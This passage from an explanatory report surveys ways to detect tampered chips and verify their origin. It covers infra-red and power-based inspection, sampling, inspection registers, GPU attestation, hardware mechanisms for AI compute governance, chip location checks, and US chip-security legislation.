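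Huang therefore wants to combine IRIS with a scan test. In a scan test, equipment links the chip's registers into a chain, loads a pattern of bits and checks the output of the logic between the registers. This can reveal small changes that the camera misses. A trojan could detect the test and produce the correct outputs until the test ends, but it would need extra gates to do so, and the infra-red image limits how many could be hidden. Combining the two methods requires the maker's cooperation, because makers usually keep the test patterns secret and often disable the scan chain before they sell the chip.

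These limits are Huang's estimates from the images. His paper and slides do not give detection rates for chips with planted trojans.

### Bare silicon or a protective coating

IRIS works only on chips whose silicon back is exposed, with no plastic, film or paint over it, and preferably polished. Such packages are common in phones. The silicon must also be lightly doped, meaning it contains few added impurities. According to Huang's slides, Intel's more heavily doped silicon scatters too much light, so the hospital could not inspect an Intel processor with IRIS.

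IRIS needs the back of the chip to be bare, but makers of security chips may cover them with a wire mesh or opaque epoxy to stop thieves from probing them. This covering also blocks the camera. Huang accepts this trade-off. He designed IRIS for people who trust nobody else, including the vendor, and he doubts that any chip can resist a thief with unlimited time.

If the hospital inspects its own chip, it can add protection afterwards. Huang suggests sealing the chip in opaque epoxy sprinkled with glitter. This doesn't help a cloud provider's customer, who never sees the chip and has to rely on somebody else's inspection. Once the inspector has sealed the chip, nobody can repeat the inspection without removing the seal. Flashbots suggests that some PUFs could protect the chip and still allow repeat inspections, because they detect damage to the back of the chip without covering it. A buyer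 would need evidence that the particular PUF detects such damage, since attackers have read SRAM PUFs through the back of the chip without harming them.

### IRIS since 2023

For the 2023 paper, Huang composed and focused every picture by hand. A year later he had a machine that photographs a whole chip in minutes. According to his slides, it costs about €5,000, compared with less than €300 for a manual version. The idea is for a few people with machines to publish reference images, and for everyone else to compare their own chips with them.

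*Open-IRIS* (Becker, 2025), an undergraduate thesis at MIT, describes another version, built for less than $1,000. Its best resolution on a standard test target was 3.47 micrometres, several times the height of a 28-nanometre gate. That is good enough to find a missing or added memory block, but not a small trojan.

Huang has also helped produce a chip for this kind of inspection. The Baochip-1x is a 22-nanometre microcontroller with a polished, exposed back and a mostly open design. In a project update on Crowd Supply, Huang writes that a small board with the chip costs about $9 and acknowledges that IRIS cannot check every wire. He reported in *Dabao Boards Are En Route & New BIO Tools!* that the first boards left the factory on 26 June 2026.

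In May 2026 Huang used infra-red images of this chip to look for places to hide memory. A few extra kilobytes would not noticeably change the chip's size or power use, and a trojan could keep them inaccessible to software until it received a secret sequence. *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (bunniestudios, 2026) argues that an extra memory block would be obvious even with a home-made camera, and that extra columns would show up in the circuits that serve them. The rows are too small to see. Someone with access to the foundry's own memory designs might be able to add an extra row, which Huang thinks would probably, but not certainly, be detectable at 22 nanometres. He concludes that an attacker could hide at most a few dozen bytes, which is enough for a copy of a cryptographic key, but the attacker would also need to hide the circuitry that steals it.

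For most buyers, the main obstacle is comparing the pictures. At the time of his 2024 talk, Huang was still trying to train software to count the gates in an image. Until such a tool works reliably, the hospital would need someone who can interpret images of a chip.

### Screening by power consumption

A plastic package blocks a camera's view of a chip's circuits, but the chip's power use still varies with the work it does. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* tests whether this variation can reveal tampering without the maker's help.

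The researchers made 2,000 recordings of the power use of an Atmel XMEGA microcontroller as it repeatedly encrypted data with clean firmware. They trained a neural network on 1,600 of these and used the other 400 to set the alarm threshold. The training data included no recordings of tampered firmware, so in principle the network could flag an attack that nobody had anticipated.

The researchers then made 2,000 recordings with firmware that contained four malicious changes. At a threshold where 1% of clean recordings set off a false alarm, the network flagged 93.2% of the tampered ones. They also tested each change separately, with 1,000 recordings apiece:

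| Change to the firmware | Flagged at 1% false alarms | Flagged at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Extra code that runs after a particular input | 100% | 100% |
| A delay after encryption | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One flipped bit in the encrypted output | 52.6% | 70.1% |
| A hidden command that returns a secret | 0% | 0% |

The researchers expected to miss the hidden command, because nothing used it during the test. They included it to show that this kind of screening covers only code that runs while the equipment is recording. An attacker who knows about the test can keep malicious code inactive until the test is over.

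The zero is still odd, because chance would have flagged about 1% of the recordings, yet the paper calls the result chance-level. The paper also reports a score of 0 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. Taken literally, that score means the network rated every recording with the hidden command as more normal than every clean one. Either the table contains an error or the recordings differed in some way unrelated to the tampering. Such a difference could also have made the other changes look easier to detect than they are.

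All the recordings came from one microcontroller in one session, so the 93.2% rate applies to recordings, not chips. Genuine chips differ from one another, and the experiment could not show whether the network would mistake those differences for tampering. All four changes were in firmware, including one that the paper describes as a hardware trojan.

The method is proposed as a filter to choose which chips to X-ray or analyze destructively. Even with the filter, this testing could be expensive, because a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 100 of every 10,000 clean chips.

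### Circuit changes that look the same

An electron microscope can also miss a change if the altered circuit looks like the original. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* measures how often this could happen when an attacker swaps one standard cell for another. The researchers used public electron-microscope images of four chips, made in 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre processes. They combined up to 50 images of each type of cell to remove noise, then compared each type with every other type that has the same width but a different function.

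In all four processes, the researchers found cells with different functions that looked almost the same. The 28-nanometre chip was the worst, with five pairs that their method could not tell apart. Sharper pictures alone would not solve this, because the visible features of those cells are in the same places. The researchers also designed, but did not manufacture, altered versions of a processor to show that swapping a few cells for lookalikes could disable an important protection.

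The result applies to one kind of image, taken from the back of the chip. More expensive techniques that show differences in doping might distinguish some of the pairs. The researchers did not test whether electrical measurements would reveal the swaps. IRIS would not help, since its images are much coarser.

Chip designers can prevent the problem before manufacture. The researchers told their design software not to use any of the nine cell types in the five matching pairs. An attacker could still insert one of these cells, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced. The restriction increased the chip's area by only 0.013% and its power use by only 0.022%. A buyer who plans to rely on microscope inspection should ask the designer for this restriction.

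### How many chips to test

Thorough inspection is too slow or destructive to use on every chip, so laboratories test a sample. If a fraction *p* of all chips are altered and the laboratory tests *n* chips at random, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

This assumes that the test never misses. For 300 chips, the results are:

| Share of chips altered | Chance that 300 tests find one | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
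|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | About 30,000 |

If one chip in a batch of 10,000 had been altered, the laboratory would have to test 9,500 to have a 95% chance of finding it. A destructive test would leave the buyers with 500 chips.

When a test detects only a fraction *d* of altered chips, *pd* replaces *p* in the formula. Suppose power screening detected the flipped bit in 52.6% of altered chips, as it did in recordings. If 1% of chips had this change, the chance of detecting at least one in 300 tests would fall from 95% to 79%. If the test cannot detect a change, *d* is zero and a larger sample does not help.

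A trojan in the masks is easier to sample for, because every chip printed from them has it. One chip is enough if the test can detect the trojan and the laboratory has a trustworthy reference. Comparing the chips with each other would not reveal the trojan, since they would all match. The best reference is the layout, but foundries usually keep it confidential, even when the designers publish their circuit code, as OpenTitan's designers do. Some older processes have public layout rules, but Flashbots estimates that making a chip at 130 nanometres instead of 28 can cost 20 times as much. Flashbots suggests that a foundry could instead show the layout to a few inspectors, who would publish a verified image of the chip, but the buyer would then have to trust inspectors the foundry had picked.

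Whether sampling deters an attacker depends on what the attacker stands to gain and lose. Suppose a successful attack is worth *R*, getting caught costs *C*, and the chance of getting caught is *q*. The attack pays on average only if

(1 − *q*)*R* > *qC*

The reward has to be more than 19 times *C* when *q* = 95%, but only more than about 3% of *C* when *q* = 3%. A foundry that alters one chip in a hundred therefore takes a serious risk, while somebody who alters only the hospital's chip takes very little. If nobody can identify the interceptor, *C* may be no more than the price of the chip.

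### The Flashbots inspection register

Flashbots has outlined a public inspection scheme that would make it harder to target one buyer. It would work like this:

1. The seller enters each chip's public key in a public register. Inspectors and buyers also register, and inspectors may have to put down a deposit or get approval from a committee.
2. A random draw assigns chips to inspectors. If there are too many chips, the inspectors check only a random fraction.
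3. The inspectors publish signed reports of every pass and failure.
4. A second inspector examines any chip that fails. Some chips that pass go back into the draw for another inspection.
5. Another random draw assigns the approved chips to buyers.

When a chip later signs an attestation, anyone can look up its key and see whether it passed.

The draw among buyers matters most for the hospital. Suppose it will receive one chip from a batch of 10,000. If an attacker alters one chip before the draw, the hospital has a 1 in 10,000 chance of receiving it. Altering 100 chips raises the chance of the hospital receiving an altered chip to only 1%, and inspectors who check 300 chips would then have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. To target one customer, the attacker must now alter a large share of the batch, which sampling detects well.

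Flashbots published the scheme as a sketch to encourage further research. It does not specify how the committee would settle disputes. It also assumes that inspectors have a non-destructive test that can find trojans in chips with their protection already in place, and IRIS is not yet such a test.

### Dishonest inspectors

Random assignment stops a manufacturer from choosing a friendly inspector, but not from bribing many of them. Suppose 30% of inspectors will pass an altered chip, the others always detect it, and 20% of passed chips get one recheck. The chip's chance of approval is

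0.3 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 26%

Without rechecks it would be 30%, so rechecks provide little protection against a single altered chip. They work better against an inspector who cheats repeatedly. Each bad chip that the inspector passes has a 14% chance of going to an honest colleague, so after ten such chips the chance of exposure is about 78%.

Flashbots also suggests slipping known bad chips into the process to catch inspectors who do not look, and letting whistleblowers pay a deposit to have a particular chip tested. It recommends choosing inspectors from different countries and kinds of organisation. This matters because the calculation treats inspectors as independent, and a government could pressure every inspector within its borders at once. The committee that approves inspectors would be an obvious target too.

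### Tampering after the inspection

The draw hides a chip's destination only until someone writes an address on the box. After that, an interceptor can target the hospital again. Checking the chip against the register would reveal a substitute with a different key, but not a component added to the server's board. It also wouldn't reveal a change to the approved chip if the chip's protection failed and the key survived.

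Each inspection also gives another person physical access to the chip, and a dishonest inspector might extract its key. The key already exists at that point because the register identifies chips by their keys from the start. Creating the key on delivery would avoid this risk, but the register would then need another way to identify the chip before delivery.

If inspectors must add a protective coating after examining a chip, a second inspector can check the coating but not the chip underneath. Flashbots suggests randomly choosing whether to coat each chip before it goes to the next inspector, and destroying some coated chips to examine them. Frequent challenges after delivery might reveal some later attacks, but not one that happens before the challenges begin.

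### Tests that destroy the evidence

Destructive analysis is the most reliable way to find small trojans, but afterwards it is hard to prove which registered chip was inspected. If an inspector publishes a picture of a trojan and says it came from the chip with public key *B*, that chip has been destroyed, so it can't answer a challenge and a second inspector can't examine it. Even if the chip signed a challenge before the analysis, the inspector could have photographed a different chip. A dishonest inspector could therefore frame the manufacturer or hide a real trojan.

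Flashbots mentions microscopes that sign their images as a possible remedy. Signed images would be harder to fake, but they would not show which key the photographed chip had held. Laboratories could also divide a batch among several inspectors who do not trust each other, so that no single inspector could invent or hide a widespread problem.

Inspectors can then use destructive tests to draw a conclusion about the whole batch, as long as the maker registered every chip before learning which ones they would open. If they open 300 chips from a batch of 10,000 and find no tampering, the hospital can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the chips were altered. Nearly 100 of the remaining 9,700 chips could still be altered, including the hospital's.

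## AI accelerators and buyers who distrust the maker

Opening 300 chips to learn about the other 9,700 is expensive when the chips are AI accelerators, which are processors built for the many multiplications in AI models. Opening a chip destroys it, so at $30,000 each, a plausible price for a recent accelerator, the test would cost $9 million. Many customers rent accelerators in a data centre and never touch the hardware, so they rely on the signed report that the accelerator produces. This works if the customer trusts the maker, but a government buyer may not trust a company from a rival country.

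### Checking an Nvidia accelerator

Nvidia sells most of the world's AI accelerators, which are graphics processing units (GPUs) adapted for AI. The H100, announced in 2022, was its first with a full attestation system. Nvidia writes a unique secret key into each chip's fuses during manufacture and certifies the matching public key.

Suppose the hospital rents an H100 from a cloud provider to analyse medical scans. It can check the GPU as follows:

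1. The hospital's software chooses a random number and passes it to the GPU through Nvidia's driver.
2. The GPU returns its certificates and a signed report containing the random number and measurements of its firmware and settings.
3. The hospital verifies the certificates up to Nvidia's root key, asks an Nvidia server whether any of them have been revoked, and checks the report's signature.
4. The hospital downloads the reference values that Nvidia has signed for those versions of the firmware and driver, and compares them with the measurements.

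The hospital can run the last two steps itself or leave them to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, which returns a signed result. Either way, Nvidia supplies the root key, the revocation list and the reference values.

The report covers only one chip. Nvidia's eight-GPU boards of this generation also have four switch chips that carry data between the GPUs, so a complete check of a board involves 12 reports. The hospital also needs a report from the server's main processor, because the software that checks the GPU runs there. TEE.fail describes stealing attestation keys from Intel servers and using them to undermine the GPU check too. An attacker who forges the processor's report can present a genuine GPU's report while running the customer's work without protection.

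### What Caliptra changes

In 2022, AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced Caliptra, an open-source root of trust for data-centre chips. A chip company builds Caliptra into its own processor, so an implant has no exposed wires to tap between the processor and a separate security chip.

Caliptra derives its keys by the DICE method, so altered firmware gets different keys. Anyone can read its circuit code and firmware, so a buyer of an otherwise closed accelerator can at least learn how the part that holds the keys is supposed to work. Competing companies use the same design, so a flaw that one of them finds can be fixed for all.

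Caliptra also helps with keys copied before delivery. The chip derives its first identity from a secret *u* installed at the factory. After delivery, the owner can burn a random value *x* into the fuses, and the chip uses both to derive a second identity. In simplified form,

*K*₁ = KDF(*u*)

*K*₂ = KDF(*K*₁ ‖ *x*)

Someone who copied *u* at the factory can compute *K*₁ but not *K*₂. However, the first identity signs the certificate for the second, so the owner has to record the new public key in person, as with any new key certified by an old one.

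Only the Caliptra block has an open design, and a root of trust uses a tiny fraction of the transistors in an accelerator such as the H100, which has about 80 billion. If the maker put a back door elsewhere in the chip, Caliptra would still produce a valid report. Before paying extra for Caliptra, a buyer should ask whether the accelerator contains it and whether customers can set *x* themselves.

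### The H20 dispute

Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker variant of the H100, to comply with US limits on exports to China. In mid-July 2025 the company said that the US government would let it resume sales. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain possible back doors in the chip. The regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips, and American experts who had reportedly described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature.

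Nvidia denied that its chips have back doors. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote a few days later that they contain no kill switches or spyware either, and that building in such features would help hackers and hostile states. Chinese authorities nevertheless discouraged companies from buying the H20, and by late August Nvidia had reportedly asked suppliers to pause work on it.

A proof of origin could not have settled whether Nvidia had put a back door in its chips. A valid certificate would have shown that Nvidia made the chip, which nobody doubted. Matching measurements would have shown that the chip was running the firmware Nvidia released. If Nvidia had put a back door in that firmware, every unaltered chip would have contained it and still passed both checks.

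China has not published evidence of a back door in the H20. It also had a commercial reason to make the accusation, since it wants its companies to buy Chinese accelerators. Nvidia's denial is not strong evidence either, because the company had billions of dollars in sales to protect. The accusation remains unproven, but the regulator had some reason to worry about future chips, because members of Congress had introduced a bill that May to require location checks.

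A cautious Chinese buyer could have run H20s in a data centre with no outside connection. That would block a remote shutdown command and stop the chips from sending data out, but it would not stop a circuit that disables the chip on a set date. To look for such a circuit, the buyer would need to examine the silicon, but the H20's gates are far too small for Huang's infra-red camera to resolve.

### Verifying the factory

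Buyers who distrust the maker need evidence about the chip's design and manufacture. In the University of Oxford paper *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) survey ways to get it. They model threats from design through manufacturing and highlight the attacks that would do the most damage. They conclude that no existing countermeasure is sufficient on its own and recommend combining several.

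How much a combination helps depends on whether one attacker can defeat several checks at once. Suppose that a review of the design misses 20% of malicious changes, monitoring at the factory misses 50%, and microscope images miss 30%. These numbers are invented. If the checks fail independently, a change gets past all three 3% of the time:

0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.03

Suppose the attacker also supplies the reference layout for the microscope images. The images will always match the doctored layout, so the third check never catches the tampering and the overall miss rate rises to 10%. An attacker who also controls the design review and the factory monitoring will always succeed.

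Such cooperation between attackers is a serious possibility because most chip design companies own no factory and rely on foundries abroad. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) rates the severity of hardware trojan threats when different parties in the supply chain collude. A buyer comparing two sets of checks should therefore consider both the number of checks and who could corrupt each one.

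Ilhan and colleagues propose matching the level of assurance to how critical the chip is, with the most demanding checks reserved for products and processes where an attack would do the most harm. In the hospital, for example, a thermometer's microcontroller might need only a valid certificate, while a server's security chip might need to come from a batch that inspectors had sampled. Accelerators that two states use to monitor an arms agreement might justify inspectors in the factory.

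Sorting chips into tiers makes the cost more manageable, but a chip's price is a poor guide to its tier. A cheap management controller can restart a server full of expensive accelerators and rewrite the server's firmware. If the controller is in a lower tier than the accelerators, an attacker will target the controller first.

The paper also calls for neutral verification authorities and ways to share data without exposing trade secrets. Such an authority could check the layouts that foundries keep confidential. Neutrality may be harder to arrange when the parties are the United States and China, since both can pressure companies and experts in other countries. A joint team with inspectors from both states might work better, because each state would need to trust only its own inspectors.

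### Chips that rival states could both trust

Two rival states that agreed to limit the training of powerful AI models would each want to know how much computing the other was doing. Several proposals would have the chips keep count. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, compares three designs:

| Design | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded blocks | Thousands of small circuits each allow a licensed amount of computing | The blocks are spread across the chip, with no single protective boundary |
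| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) | A separate processor in a sealed enclosure monitors all traffic to and from the AI chip | The processor is a single point of failure |
| Existing counters | Software reads performance counters already in the GPU | Firmware can reach the counters, which Nvidia built for debugging |

Each embedded block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the transistors in an H100. Reading the existing counters would be cheapest. Ansari considers this adequate for regulating cooperative domestic companies but the weakest option against a determined adversary.

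FlexHEG is the most ambitious of the three. The proposal recommends that the extra "guarantee processor" use an open root of trust, such as OpenTitan or Caliptra, whose design both states could read. They would not have to trust the AI chip to report its own work, because the guarantee processor sees every instruction and piece of data that crosses the chip's boundary. Nobody has established how much this would slow the AI chip.

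An open design does not settle who should make the guarantee processor. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes that an international body oversee production. The body's representatives would watch the factory through cameras, and the manufacturing machines could be locked to the approved design unless a representative authorised a change. Inspectors would image the chips in great detail, and security researchers would receive randomly chosen devices to attack.

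A saboteur would then have to compromise several machines without the overseers noticing, insert back doors into particular batches, and rig the random draw so that those batches all went to a testing facility under the saboteur's control. The final sampling or imaging might still expose the back doors. Such sabotage would be very hard for an outsider but easier for the government of the country where the factory is, so inspectors from the rival state would be essential.

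The two states could also each make a guarantee processor and put both in the enclosure. The count would be more reliable because a cheat would have to corrupt both processors to hide computing from it. But the contents of the chip would be less private, since either processor could contain a spying device.

### Tamper evidence instead of tamper-proofing

Any such device would spend years in the hands of a state that might want to cheat and would have the laboratories and time to try. Ansari argues that designers should aim to make tampering evident rather than impossible. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors put seals and cameras on nuclear material. A state can break a seal but must expect the inspectors to notice.

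Tamper evidence is a much more realistic standard than tamper-proofing, because the device only has to make an attack visible before the attacker benefits from it. Attackers have extracted secrets from processors, PUFs and protected memory, and a tamper-proof device would have to withstand methods that nobody has invented yet.

Suppose inspectors visit at random times, on average once a month, and examine every enclosure. A state breaks the seals to start a secret training run that takes three months. The chance that no inspector comes during the run is *e*^−3, or about 5%. If visits averaged one every three months, the chance would be 37%, and the state might take the risk.

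The calculation assumes that tampering leaves a mark, but software can be used to steal a key without damaging a physical seal, as in the attack on AMD's Milan processors. A state that stole the guarantee processor's key this way could forge the processor's reports while the enclosure remained intact. The two states would also have to agree on how to treat a seal that cracked in transit, because an accident and a careful attack might look the same.

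Time may be a bigger obstacle than the engineering. Ansari cites an estimate that developing chips with such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years, and deploying them widely would take another four years. If companies began in January 2027, wide deployment would come between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. The approach also depends on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips, and Ansari expects that concentration to decline.

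*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do without a chip that both sides trust. Taps on every data cable between a data centre and the outside world would record hashes of all traffic. An auditor could later choose some of that traffic and require the operator to send the original data to a secure verification facility. If the operator supplied different data, the hashes would not match. The auditor would need to be sure that the taps covered every cable, including any the operator had not declared.

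### Committing to a list of chips

An agreement to limit computing would also need a count of the chips in existence. Most advanced accelerators come from one foundry, TSMC in Taiwan. Cankaya argues in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* that TSMC must have kept a list of the electronic identifiers set in chips during manufacture. Publishing the list would expose confidential information about TSMC's customers, but the company could use a hash tree to commit to the list without revealing it.

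A commitment is a short value that fixes the contents of a list without revealing them. Suppose the list has only four chips, with identifiers *i*₁ to *i*₄. TSMC chooses a secret random number for each chip, *z*₁ to *z*₄, and computes

*y*₁ = H(*z*₁ ‖ *i*₁), and likewise *y*₂, *y*₃ and *y*₄

*y*₁₂ = H(*y*₁ ‖ *y*₂)

*y*₃₄ = H(*y*₃ ‖ *y*₄)

*T* = H(*y*₁₂ ‖ *y*₃₄)

TSMC publishes only *T*. If it later changes, adds or removes a chip, the list will no longer produce *T*.

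An inspector now finds chip 3 in a data centre and wants to know whether it is on the list. TSMC gives the inspector *z*₃, *y*₄ and *y*₁₂. The inspector then:

1. reads *i*₃ from the chip and computes *y*₃ = H(*z*₃ ‖ *i*₃)
2. combines *y*₃ with *y*₄ to get *y*₃₄
3. combines *y*₁₂ with *y*₃₄ and compares the result with *T*

If the values match, chip 3 is on the list. The inspector has seen two hashes that depend on the other chips, but not their identifiers. The random numbers prevent the inspector from recovering them by hashing every possible identifier until one matches.

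The proof stays short even for a long list. Each additional hash doubles the number of chips the tree can hold, so a proof for a list of ten million chips needs 24 hashes, or 768 bytes at 32 bytes each.

The proof does not show that the list is complete. If TSMC made a fifth chip and left it off, the proofs for the other four would still be valid. To look for missing chips, auditors would have to compare the list with other evidence, such as the number of wafers the factory bought and the share of dies that passed their tests. Publishing *T* soon after manufacture helps, because TSMC may not yet know which chips somebody will want to hide.

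The proof also concerns an identifier, so it has the same weakness as AMD's provenance records unless each entry includes a public key that the inspector can use to challenge the chip. Even then, an operator with two data centres could hide a missing chip by showing inspectors another chip twice, either moving it between visits or relaying challenges to it. The proof also wouldn't detect a trojan built in by TSMC, because the chip would still be on the list.

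### Where a chip is and whether anyone altered it

Location verification tests where a chip is, while tamper detection tests whether somebody has changed it. Neither can replace the other, because a smuggled accelerator may be unaltered, and one with altered firmware may never have left its data centre. A customer may care only about tampering, but export officials also need to know the location.

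Timing a signed answer, the method proposed against relays, can also verify location. Suppose a trusted server in Singapore challenges an accelerator and gets a valid answer in 5 milliseconds. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the chip can be at most 750 kilometres away:

300 × 5 ÷ 2 = 750

Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would take at least 17 milliseconds to answer a query from Singapore. A smuggler can delay the answer but cannot make it arrive sooner than that. However, the test cannot distinguish Singapore from Kuala Lumpur, and a chip in Singapore may answer slowly only because the network is busy.

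A location check and a proof of origin establish different things, but both depend on the same secret key. If a smuggler copied the key before shipping the chip to Shenzhen, a computer in Singapore could respond in the chip's place. Good tamper resistance therefore makes location checks more reliable. Neither test identifies the person using the chip, who may be renting it over the internet from another country.

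### The Chip Security Act

US lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of advanced AI chips to China. As of 8 December 2026, it was close to becoming law. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March, and estimates that it would cost the government $12 million through 2031 if Congress provided the money. After the committee's approval, supporters tried to attach the bill to the annual defence bill.

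The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of that bill, for fiscal 2027, on 8 December. *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) lists the Chip Security Act as one of three chip export measures in the bill and relays a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass them within days. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, reported that the House could vote that week and quoted a former White House official who said the legislation would require licences for remote access to AI chips, a problem that location checks cannot solve.

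An amendment published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) in June would oblige the Commerce Department, within a year of the law taking effect, to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks for illegal diversion. The final text may differ.

The mechanism can be outside the chip. Under a 2025 draft from the U.S. House of Representatives, it could be timed signals, regular audits at the customer's site, or certifications by a US company that kept control of the chips. An audit could satisfy such a rule without any cryptography, but an auditor who only counts boxes could miss replicas like those in the alleged smuggling case, which a challenge to each chip would expose.

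The chip industry has not been united on whether the stricter options would work. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had told him privately that they could meet the requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that they never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster has an interest in the bill's success, so his account is suggestive but not conclusive.

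The law could also make disputes like the one over the H20 harder to resolve. A chip that answers location challenges from a US company or agency has a function that serves someone other than its owner. Publishing that function's code would let a foreign buyer see what it was meant to do, but the buyer would still have to trust that Nvidia had added nothing else.

### Section 1513 of the 2026 defence act

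Section 1513 of the US defence act for fiscal 2026 concerns the military's own purchases of AI. It became law on 18 December 2025, according to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The section requires the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI systems it uses and to weigh the benefits of each requirement against its cost. Lawfare reports that the framework covers physical and cyber security, and that its standards will become requirements in the relevant contracts.

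The section applies to companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the Pentagon. It could eventually make them check the origin of their accelerators, but it does not itself require attestation or any other proof of origin. According to Mondaq, it sets no deadline for the framework, only a date of 16 June 2026 for a progress report to Congress. That date has passed, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a framework since.

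Contractors may wait a long time for the framework. It is supposed to become part of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, the Pentagon's existing security scheme for contractors, which began with a provision in the fiscal 2020 defence act and took years to come into effect. The Pentagon is now also revising that scheme, and officials were still working through industry comments in September 2026, according to *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026).
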